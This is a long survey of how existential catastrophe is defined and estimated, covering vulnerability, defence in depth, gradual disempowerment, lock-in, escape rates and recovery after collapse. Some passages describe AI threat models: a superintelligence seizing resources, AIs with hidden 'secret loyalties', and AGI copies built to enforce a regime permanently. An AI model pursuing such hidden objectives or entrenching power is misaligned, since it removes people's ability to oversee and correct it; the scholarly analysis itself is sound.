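If only worthless futures count as existential catastrophes, Ines and Karl both report a risk of 10 per cent. Eliminating that risk, while keeping the other futures in the same proportions, would add 9.5 to Ines's expected value and 4.4 to Karl's. Turning every future worth 30 into one worth 60 would add 18 to Karl's expected value and nothing to Ines's. Because Ines accepts Dichotomy, a policymaker can learn nearly everything about how good she expects the future to be from her 10 per cent, but Karl's figure omits most of that information. If value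 is graded, a forecaster needs to report a probability distribution over how good the future will be.

Such distributions are hard to compare because the "best feasible future" depends on what each forecaster thinks is possible. Someone who thinks humans will never leave the solar system might score the common-sense utopia at 90 out of 100. Someone who expects humans to settle 10²² star systems might score it below 0.1. MacAskill and Trammell would classify that score as near zero, so making the utopia permanent would count as a failure to survive. Moorhouse warns against imagining such a future as barren, since its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed all the good in history so far.

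Forecasters could avoid some of this trouble by again describing outcomes and leaving readers to value them. But they would still need a question that clearly separates a future worth 30 from one worth 60, which is much harder to write than a question about extinction.

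## Existential risk as the vulnerability of societies

Some writers on existential risk prefer to start with how societies fail and why one society survives a shock that destroys another. A question about extinction is easier to write, but it can lead researchers to look only for things that could kill everyone.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, broadly accept Bostrom's description of the outcomes to avoid. They object that researchers have mostly studied one route to those outcomes, in which a single spectacular event causes them directly. To widen the search, they borrow a scheme from disaster studies:

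existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of harm, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness within society, such as buildings too weak to withstand that earthquake. Exposure is the contact between the two, which exists if the buildings stand in an earthquake zone. Liu and colleagues give no units for these factors, so the equation shows what an analyst should examine but can't be used to calculate a probability.

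For a few hazards, the other two factors hardly matter. If a physics experiment made this region of space uninhabitable, no form of government would help. Liu and colleagues call this an existential hazard, and argue that such a hazard would be sufficient for an existential catastrophe but isn't necessary. Something has to set off a collapse, but in a fragile enough society it could be one minor event, or many that nobody notices.

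They classify vulnerabilities by how they arise:

| Origin | Example |
|---|---|
| Human existence itself | People need regular food, so a long volcanic winter could starve them |
| Failure to act | Nobody has deployed a defence against asteroids |
| Careless action | Centralised electricity grids could fail in a solar storm |
| Intention | Nuclear forces stand ready to launch on a warning that may be false |

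Few governments want the accidental nuclear war in the last row, but those that rely on deterrence deliberately accept some risk of it. As the theorist Kenneth Boulding observed, nuclear weapons with no chance of going off would not deter anybody.

Liu and colleagues also draw on historical research into the collapse of civilisations, which was often slow and undramatic (hence the "boring" in their title). Past collapses were limited to one region. Liu and colleagues worry that the same causes could now bring down all societies, because societies have come to depend on one another. This is plausible, but the trade links that spread a shortage also let other regions send food.

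The scheme also helps identify side effects. AI surveillance might stop a terrorist from engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or weaken deterrence by revealing the location of nuclear forces. An analyst who studied only pandemics would see the benefit but miss both side effects.

### Three layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) keep extinction as the outcome and argue that most harmful events pose almost no risk of it because they would have to get past three layers of defence. Prevention stops an event from starting, response stops it from becoming a global catastrophe, and resilience lets some people survive and recover from a global catastrophe.

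Governments might prevent a terrorist group from releasing an engineered virus by restricting access to dangerous information. If the group succeeds, the virus still has to spread through many rounds of infection, which gives health services time to respond. If health services fail to contain it, the virus can cause human extinction only if it also reaches people who go months without outside contact or have several years' food in store.

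In terms of probability:

P(extinction) = P(prevention fails) × P(response then fails) × P(resilience then fails)

If the three chances were 10, 20 and 5 per cent, for example, their product would be 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of them would halve the product. This helps to explain why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues usually recommend investing in all three layers, since the cheapest improvements may be in whichever layer people have neglected.

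They also point to risk factors, such as bad global governance, that would weaken the defences without killing everyone. If bad governance doubled all three chances of failure, the risk of extinction would rise eightfold, to 0.8 per cent. ÓhÉigeartaigh makes a related point about nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage. It is unclear whether any of them could cause extinction, but a civilisation that avoided them or handled them well would have more resources and better coordination to deal with a threat that could.

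### The "techno-utopian approach"

Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to study vulnerability, but they think that the trouble starts with the definitions. In their view, the definitions based on potential and expected value belong to a "techno-utopian approach" with three main beliefs:

- transhumanism, the view that exploring forms of life beyond the present human one is valuable
- total utilitarianism, which tells people to maximize the sum of well-being, whoever has it
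- strong longtermism, which holds that people should sometimes choose whatever they expect to be best for the far future

Cremer and Kemp call this an ideal type, and allow that individual authors differ in the details.

One of their objections is that few people hold these beliefs. In a survey they cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. They conclude that a small and influential group should not decide for everyone which risks are worth taking, not that the beliefs are false.

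Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level before it holds a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp argue that leaving "potential" undefined until then does not solve the problem, because people need some idea of their potential before they can tell what threatens it. They accept that almost everyone can agree to avoid extinction without such a discussion, so their objection applies mainly to stagnation, collapse and dystopia.

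They also warn of "response risk", the danger that efforts to prevent a catastrophe will do harm. The threat of nuclear war, for instance, helped justify giving the U.S. president sole power to launch a nuclear attack. They criticize writers who treat new technology as inevitable and rarely consider banning it, and they cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification as a sign that bans can work.

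They propose separating the science from the ethics by dividing the field into four subjects. Extinction ethics would cover whether human extinction is good or bad, and existential ethics would cover which forms of society are worth having. The other two subjects, both scientific, would cover the causes and probability of global catastrophes and of extinction.

A government that ranked the results would still have to judge how bad each outcome was, and even deciding what to measure requires some value judgment. For example, *Climate Endgame* (2022), a paper on extreme climate change, sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of 25 per cent of the population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. That threshold excludes a bloodless dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis will always be partly value-laden, and that nobody can identify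 a dystopia without a moral standard.

People can also give extinction a high priority without accepting the whole techno-utopian approach. Imagine someone who wants 8 billion ordinary humans to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and who values a future life at one hundredth of a present one. If a life lasts a century, the future is worth:

8 × 10⁹ people × 10⁵ years ÷ 100 years per life × 0.01 = 8 × 10¹⁰ present lives

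That is ten times the number of people alive today. This person still adds up the value of lives but has no interest in enhanced minds or other planets. Cremer and Kemp's criticism is much stronger against Bostrom's claim that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe, because this person would be happy with stagnation.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Cremer and Kemp would ask how much a process adds to the likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world in which it occurs. They think "Is this an existential risk?" is a naive question about a hazard. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) takes a similar approach to artificial intelligence.

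She contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe from AI would be an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until some trigger caused a collapse from which it couldn't recover.

Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made it hard to know what to believe, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Hackers then use AI to attack power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. People who no longer trust official information do not cooperate with the authorities, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society with sound markets and trusted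 institutions might have survived the same blackouts.

This scenario does not fit easily with Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* (2025), a review that covers global catastrophic risk, reports that researchers in the field count a single chain of events as an existential catastrophe, but not a multitude of independent small events. The disruptions in Kasirzadeh's scenario make one another worse, so they are not independent and could count as a single chain. Ord could also treat the moment when recovery became impossible as the decisive event. The two hypotheses would then give different causes for the catastrophe but could share a definition of it.

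Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread globally, but the same supply chains later recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be irreversible. She acknowledges that researchers still need to build and validate models of how such disruptions interact, and she leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work.

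### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's story still ends with a crash. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way for humanity to lose control of its future without one. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed, since none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
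3. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the rest.
6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

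Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because businesses need their work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's "rentier states", which live largely on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Culture has had a comparable safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its followers would tend to die out with them, but such an ideology might survive if AI systems could spread it.

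Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would be hard to stop even if people noticed it, because companies and countries that insisted on keeping humans in charge would lose out to competitors that didn't. Some remedies would also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living just as it stopped depending on them.

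The process could stop at different points. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, or even grow richer, but no longer direct the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities. Only the absolute form threatens extinction, but Kulveit and colleagues regard even the relative form as an enormous loss of human potential.

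This scenario could occur even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. That makes it hard to include in a list of hazards, because there is no attack or accident whose probability an analyst could estimate.

### Resistance and branching futures

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues unfold too smoothly, because they describe feedback that makes problems worse but little that would correct them. Jedlička thinks this results in a form of technological determinism, in which AI advances and society does little in response.

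Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could change the course of events. People's expectations can affect outcomes, as when customers ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. People also organise. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Institutions differ between the European Union, China and the United States, so AI may spread at different speeds in each, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

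The "social singularity" of the title is an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough. It could come before the breakthrough and even prevent it.

The criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario is fair, since almost nobody in it tries to change course before the blackouts. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that automated police could predict and suppress protests and that competition would wear down anyone who held out. Jedlička admits that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived and that some futures may still end in disempowerment.

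An estimate should therefore include the probability that effective resistance doesn't come in time. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40 per cent chance that competition would disempower humanity if nobody resisted effectively, and a 70 per cent chance that effective resistance would come in time. Her estimate of disempowerment is then 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. She would also have to account for the chance that resistance leads to a war, which might itself be a catastrophe.

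### Adding up hazards

Many analysts estimate the risk from each hazard separately and then combine the results. Suppose five hazards each have a 2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. The total depends on how they are related:

| Relation between the five catastrophes | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 5 × 2% = 10% |
| Independent | 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% |
| All happen together or not at all | 2% |

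A shared vulnerability puts the total risk somewhere between the extremes. Suppose the world faces five hazards and is equally likely to be robust, with a 0.5 per cent risk from each, or fragile, with a 3.5 per cent risk from each. The average is still 2 per cent per hazard. If the hazards are independent within each kind of world, the total is 2.5 per cent in the robust world and 16.3 per cent in the fragile one. The average of these is 9.4 per cent, close to the 9.6 per cent for fully independent hazards. Ignoring the shared vulnerability therefore barely affects the total, but it would hide the best policy, which is to make a fragile world robust. Doing so lowers that world's risk by nearly 14 percentage points, whereas eliminating one hazard lowers the average risk by less than 2.

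All of these totals leave out any collapse that no single hazard would cause. Imagine five kinds of moderate shock, such as a crop failure or a large cyberattack. Each has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any decade, independently of the others, and none can destroy civilisation alone. If two or more happen in the same decade, however, there is a 5 per cent chance of a permanent collapse. The risk per decade is:

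P(two or more shocks) = 1 − 0.9⁵ − (5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 8.1%  
P(permanent collapse) ≈ 0.081 × 0.05 ≈ 0.4%

Over a century this comes to about 4 per cent. Because none of the five shocks could cause an existential catastrophe by itself, an analyst who assessed each one separately would report a total risk of zero.

It is better to ask how much each kind of shock contributes to the risk, but the contributions can't be added together. Eliminating one kind of shock would cut the risk over a century from 4.0 to 2.6 per cent, or by 1.4 points. Five such reductions add up to 7 points, more than the whole risk, because preventing either of two shocks prevents the collapse they would have caused together. Halving the chance that a combination of shocks leads to collapse would cut the risk to 2.0 per cent, a larger reduction than eliminating any one kind of shock.

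The 5 per cent estimate is the weak point, because nobody has measured how likely two moderate shocks are to destroy civilisation. Even with tools such as fault trees, analysing combinations is less manageable than listing hazards separately, since five kinds of shock can combine in groups of two or more in 26 ways, and twenty kinds in more than a million.

### What evidence would favour this account

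The case for starting from vulnerability would be stronger if the condition of a society predicted its losses better than the size of the shock did. Researchers could compare societies that suffered similar droughts or epidemics and check whether earlier signs of fragility predict which ones collapsed. If researchers could identify vulnerable societies only after they collapsed, calling a society vulnerable would mean little more than that it had collapsed.

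A general measure of a society's fragility would also be more useful if the same features protected societies against many hazards. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places would best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and four other dangers, offers some evidence that they do. Geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good governance and decentralisation appear most often as sources of resilience. But no place is resilient against every danger, and many of these features are in tension with one another. Even Australia, which is resilient in the widest range of scenarios, would need international trade. An analyst therefore can't replace the list of hazards with one general measure.

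The gradual disempowerment argument needs different evidence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, of major corporate decisions and of the creation of popular culture. A rise in these figures alone would show only that AI was doing more. It would support the argument if governments and companies also became less responsive to people as they needed them less. If strikes, elections and new laws restored people's influence as AI spread, that would support Jedlička's position.

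Some hazards would deserve separate study whatever this evidence showed. A large enough asteroid, for example, could kill everyone, however well their countries were governed. Even with strong evidence that fragile societies collapse after small shocks, we would not know whether they later recover.

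## Whether anyone can know that a lock-in or collapse is permanent

Most definitions of existential catastrophe require a permanent loss, but extinction is the only standard example that is plainly permanent. The survivors of a collapse could not know whether anyone would ever rebuild their lost cities and factories, because that would depend on descendants they would never meet. People living under a world dictatorship would be just as unsure about when it would end.

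| | Extinction | Unrecovered collapse | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a date? | Yes, the day the last human dies | The collapse does, but the failure to recover does not | Perhaps the day escape becomes very unlikely, which may pass unnoticed |
| Who could observe it? | Nobody afterwards | Survivors see the collapse but not its permanence | Rulers and subjects see the regime but not its future |
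| Can people reverse it? | No | Yes, while anyone survives | Yes, while anyone is able and willing to change the regime |
| What evidence bears on its lasting? | Biology | Past recoveries, and what survivors would have to work with | Past regimes, and the technology available to rulers |

A collapse becomes permanent only when the last survivors die, so a collapse without recovery leads slowly to extinction. A lock-in can last without humanity dying out, and whether it is permanent remains unsettled as long as the regime survives.

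Even human extinction is less final for someone who cares whether any civilisation exists, human or not. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals didn't, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also guesses that if nobody from Earth settled this part of the cosmos, there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens eventually would. The chance that this part of the cosmos stays empty is then about 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. If the replacements would be as good as humans on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears. Nobody has data on either guess, but because replacement is possible, only the loss of humans and their descendants is certain to be permanent.

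### Lock-in and path-dependence

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.) MacAskill prefers this definition to the one the word "lock-in" suggests, a state that nobody can leave. He thinks the latter misses some of the central cases, in which the people in power could change their society whenever they liked but never want to.

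Society can keep changing after a lock-in of this kind. Suppose either the United States or China is about to dominate the world permanently. The winner may change its system of government many times, but which country wins could still determine much about the long-run future.

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. MacAskill treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence and draws no sharp line between the two. He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity.

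Nobody can observe that a regime will last forever, but people can gather evidence about how likely it is to end. As with secret lock-in, rulers may have evidence that their subjects lack.

### How regimes have ended

The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's fell in less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China changed course soon after Mao's death in 1976. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), asks whether this short duration was "inherent or accidental" and thinks it was largely accidental. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Caplan believes that a less aggressive Hitler would have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their governments were very secure even while starving millions of people. Caplan concedes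 that there are few cases, since the countries of the Soviet bloc fell together and count as roughly one observation.

He thinks the weak point was succession. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farming become private in practice, and Gorbachev began reforms that he lost control of. All three had risen through the party they later changed.

A ruler who never died would not need a successor. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto a computer, or train an AI to imitate him closely, and had then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a way to do without a ruler altogether. In MacAskill's summary, a government that dominated the world could:

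1. train an AGI to understand a constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal
2. give the AGI control of the state, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution
3. store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster could destroy them all
4. use the original to check that later AIs stay loyal as they learn and change

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the U.S. Constitution means. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Moorhouse add that countries could use AI to make a treaty binding indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it, which would create a lock-in without a dictator.

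Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last much longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. Party members who hid their doubts until they had power were a greater danger to the regime than revolt. A future regime might identify such people with brain scans or genetic tests.

MacAskill suggests that rulers could go further and design their subjects. Most future beings will probably be AIs, he argues, and whoever builds them will choose their preferences. Subjects designed to approve of the regime would have no reason to revolt. The power to choose preferences could also stop cultural drift, the gradual change in values that comes when children disagree with their parents. This could happen even in a free society, if everyone chose children who shared the values of the day. People might also make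 their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot, for example, could alter his brain so that no evidence would shake his faith.

Foreign rivals can conquer a regime or undermine it by example. Communist officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea has done, but it then learns more slowly and may fall far enough behind for its neighbours to overthrow it. Caplan points out that a world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to be compared with or fall behind. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the regimes of the last century.

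Rivals might even survive without being a threat. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that settle space first could keep their shares indefinitely. In that case, MacAskill expects the initial division to have lasting effects even if nobody tries to control the future.

### Errors, quarrels and shocks

These arguments depend on technology that nobody has built yet, and their supporters know that some of the reasoning is thin. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued on his blog Cold Takes that lock-in was possible, later called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

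One objection is that errors accumulate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States might make binding promises about its use of AI, notes that people cannot yet steer AI behaviour reliably, and that making it persist across many generations of systems would presumably be harder still. Suppose each generation of AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing on the regime's values intact. The chance of getting through a thousand generations without a mistake is:

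0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's scheme partly addresses this, because each new system would be checked against a stored original instead of the system before it. That should catch random errors, but not a mistake in the original, which every copy would share. The regime would also face a trade-off, since an AI that never changes can't learn to deal with new situations, while one that learns may drift. Caplan's world government could avoid some of this by stagnating, because "avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow when there are no rivals. But a regime that has made its AI impossible to correct will have trouble if the rule turns out to be bad.

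Internal conflict could also return. Copies of Stalin would share his character, but that might include a desire to rule alone. An AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution seems safer for the regime, because officials could quarrel without controlling any weapons. The founders would still have to agree on the constitution first, so internal conflict may be more likely to prevent a lock-in than to end one.

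Finally, something from outside might bring the regime down. Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) calls events that wipe out an otherwise lasting difference "exogenous nullifying events", according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*. MacAskill expects advanced technology to predict and manage almost every environmental danger, and expects new inventions to stop causing upheaval once there is nothing left to invent. This is plausible for volcanoes and droughts but less convincing for aliens, which MacAskill thinks might well reach this part of the cosmos. A regime that met them would have to rely on defence being easier than attack.

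### The escape rate

The objections don't have to describe likely events to matter, because a very long period gives unlikely events many chances to happen. Let λ (lambda) be the escape rate, the probability in any year that people escape from the regime, given that they have not done so yet. If λ is constant, then:

P(the regime lasts T years) = exp(−λT)

| Escape rate per year | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
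|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | Almost 0 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0 |
| 0.7 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 50% |

A regime with an escape rate of 0.1 per cent a year will probably outlive any given person born under it, and would feel permanent to them, but it has almost no chance of lasting ten thousand years. To have at least an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual escape rate no higher than about 0.7 in a million (ln 2 ÷ 1,000,000).

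The rates for different causes add up, so the largest remaining one limits how long a regime is likely to last. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of escape is 1 per cent from succession, 0.5 per cent from rivals, 0.3 per cent from revolt, 0.1 per cent from cultural drift and 0.01 per cent from outside shocks. Technology that eliminated the first four would remove more than 99 per cent of the total. The regime would then have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but still almost no chance of lasting a million. Anyone who claims that a lock-in would last a million years has to show that every cause of escape would almost disappear.

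MacAskill's best answer is that a regime's risk of collapse may fall over time. He imagines a world government whose leaders can make themselves secure for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each stage, it has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten stages (10,230 years) and a 42 per cent chance of surviving seventeen (1.3 million years). If the risk instead stayed at 5 per cent per decade, the regime would have almost no chance of lasting even ten thousand years.

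The short lives of past regimes don't settle whether a future lock-in could be permanent. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot and stays there. The comparison shows that constant change in the past is compatible with stability later, but any reason to think that history can settle in this way has to come from the arguments about technology.

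Escape velocity also makes it harder to say when a lock-in happened. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have achieved a lock-in. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence, and AI then enforces institutions based on liberal ideas, some of the founders' values may last for an extremely long time. The crucial event would then have happened in the eighteenth century, when nobody could have known its significance.

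Watching a regime survive gives surprisingly little evidence that it is permanent. Imagine an observer who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a new regime has an escape rate of 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that its escape rate is zero. She updates by Bayes' rule as the years pass (and lives a very long time):

| Years the regime has lasted | Probability that its escape rate is zero |
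|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 23% |
| 5,000 | 94% |

Someone who watches a regime survive for a century learns almost nothing about whether it is permanent. Survival alone would make the observer confident only after the regime had lasted about as long as recorded history, so in practice evidence of permanence has to come from how the regime works.

Her uncertainty also affects the forecast she should make on the first day. She should average the regime's chances of lasting ten thousand years under the two escape rates, which gives about 10 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the escape rate is zero. If she averaged the escape rates instead, she would get 0.09 per cent, which implies about a 0.01 per cent chance that the regime lasts that long.

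### Recovery after a collapse

Escaping a collapse means rebuilding. Among the works discussed here, Luisa Rodriguez's draft is the most detailed attempt to estimate the chances of rebuilding. She finished it in 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She considers a severe case in which the survivors' descendants have lost industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering.

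The history of farming suggests that civilisation could recover from a collapse. People in several separate regions began to farm within about 5,000 years of one another, after the last glacial period ended and the climate became stable, so farming doesn't seem to require extraordinary luck. The industrial revolution is more worrying because it happened only once. However, *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* points out that industry spread around the world within decades, before other societies had time to develop it independently. The fact that it happened once is therefore weaker evidence that it was unlikely, but as the post acknowledges, this gives no positive reason to expect it to happen again. Rodriguez adds that Song China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery around the eleventh century, and some historians think it came close to industrialising.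 Others think Britain had an unusual combination of coal, high wages, educated inventors and a culture of innovation.

Survivors would also have advantages that early humans lacked, such as scrap metal to melt down, old tools to copy and books to read. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 900,000 of them in countries without nuclear weapons. Roughly 80,000 libraries are in very dry countries unlikely to be involved in a nuclear war, where books might last for centuries.

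However, earlier generations have already used up the most accessible natural resources. Knowledge can disappear even when examples of it remain. Europeans walked past the Pantheon for centuries without knowing how to make Roman concrete. Skills that people learn by practice are especially vulnerable in a small population, where few pupils outperform their teachers. A population that can barely feed itself may also be afraid to risk its harvest on a new method, and so remain small and poor.

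Rodriguez puts the recovery time at somewhere between 100 and 33,000 years. She then asks whether natural disasters would kill the survivors first. Her results fit a race between two constant rates. If recovery takes R years on average and natural extinction takes E years on average, then:

P(recovery before extinction) = E ÷ (E + R)

Her main estimate of E is 870,000 years, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. With that estimate, the chance of recovery is 97 per cent if R is 30,000 years and 99.99 per cent if R is 100 years. She also considers an E as low as 14,000 years, based on the much shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone. This lowers the chance of recovery to 32 per cent if R is 30,000 years.

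The formula gives high answers partly because it assumes that survivors would always succeed if they had enough time. The chance that something would block recovery altogether has to be accounted for separately. If that chance were 10 per cent, the 97 per cent would fall to 87 per cent, and the obstacle would account for most of the chance of failure. Since writing the draft, Rodriguez has come to think long-term stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

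Other models assume recovery even more directly. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates a thousand years of growth and collapse, in which an "existential risk event" can cause a collapse in any year. Civilisation then lies dormant for a fixed period and starts again. The model can show how much of the time a civilisation would spend in ruins, but it provides no evidence that ruined civilisations recover. Its "existential" events would also not count as existential catastrophes under most philosophical definitions.

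After a collapse, any one group of survivors could start a recovery. Rodriguez doubts that every group would reject technology for thousands of years, or that anyone without advanced technology could force them to. A world regime, however, might be able to stop every group from escaping its control. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be less durable than a well-designed lock-in, if both leave people alive.

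### Onset and persistence

An estimate of lock-in needs at least two parts:

P(a lock-in lasting T years) = P(onset) × P(it lasts T years, given onset)

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours divides the problem in a similar way in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. A regime would have to gain dominance over much of the world, and then entrench it against foreign competition, resistance and social change. Different evidence bears on each step. Evidence about onset might include how coups succeed, or whether AI systems have "secret loyalties", which are hidden objectives that favour a particular group. The post *Here Are The Pathways* recommends auditing AI systems for these. Evidence about persistence would include succession, rivals and copying errors. The two probabilities are not independent, since a group that used AI to seize power would also have AI to help keep it.

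Caplan gives a single probability of 5 per cent that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. At a constant rate, that is about 0.5 per cent for each century in which such a government might begin. This fits his 2008 remark on Econlib that anyone his chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously.

His 5 per cent is compatible with very different views about permanence. If the escape rate is 0.1 per cent, the estimate implies a 13.6 per cent chance of onset and almost no chance of a regime that lasts a million years. If the rate is 0.7 in a million, it implies a 5 per cent chance of onset and a 2.5 per cent chance of a million-year regime. Caplan also says his estimate would fall to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries didn't decrease, and rise to 25 per cent if that number fell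 to one. A single world government would give totalitarians more to seize and fewer rivals to fear afterwards, so these figures also combine the chance of onset with the chance of persistence.

He was still right to name a finite period. People could observe whether a world government that takes power this century lasts until 3000, and forecasters can compare that period with the lifespans of earlier regimes. But there is no date on which anyone could confirm that the government is permanent. When asked about permanence, people can also mistake "longer than I can imagine" for "forever", although the two may differ by a factor of a million.

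A finite period can't replace permanence in arguments about value, however. A thousand-year dictatorship followed by full recovery would not be an existential catastrophe on the accounts based on potential or expected value, because it would take up only a millionth of the billion years for which humanity could flourish on Earth. Arguments that use those accounts therefore depend on the chance that the escape rate is close to zero, even if that chance is small.

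Estimators would do best to give the probability that such a regime arises, and then the chances that it lasts for a century, a thousand years, ten thousand years and a million years. Past regimes offer some guidance about the chance of lasting a century and a little about the chance of lasting a thousand years. The chances for the longer periods depend on whether technology could remove every cause that has ended a regime so far, which estimators cannot determine by counting past regimes.

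## What the past record and models can show

There is no record of permanent regimes from which to estimate their probability, but humanity's survival so far is evidence about the risk of extinction. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use it to limit the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. This evidence covers all natural hazards, including unknown ones, which would be missed by adding up the risks from asteroids, eruptions and other known hazards.

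### The survival bound

As with regimes, a constant hazard rate μ gives a probability of e^(−μt) of surviving for t years. Fossils show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. The probability of lasting that long is:

at a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000: e^(−200,000 ÷ 14,000) ≈ 0.0000006  
at a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000: e^(−200,000 ÷ 87,000) ≈ 0.10

The first rate would have given humanity less than a one in a million chance of still being here, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard it as almost certainly too high. The second would have given it a 10 per cent chance, which makes that rate doubtful but far from impossible. Older starting points give lower limits:

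| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

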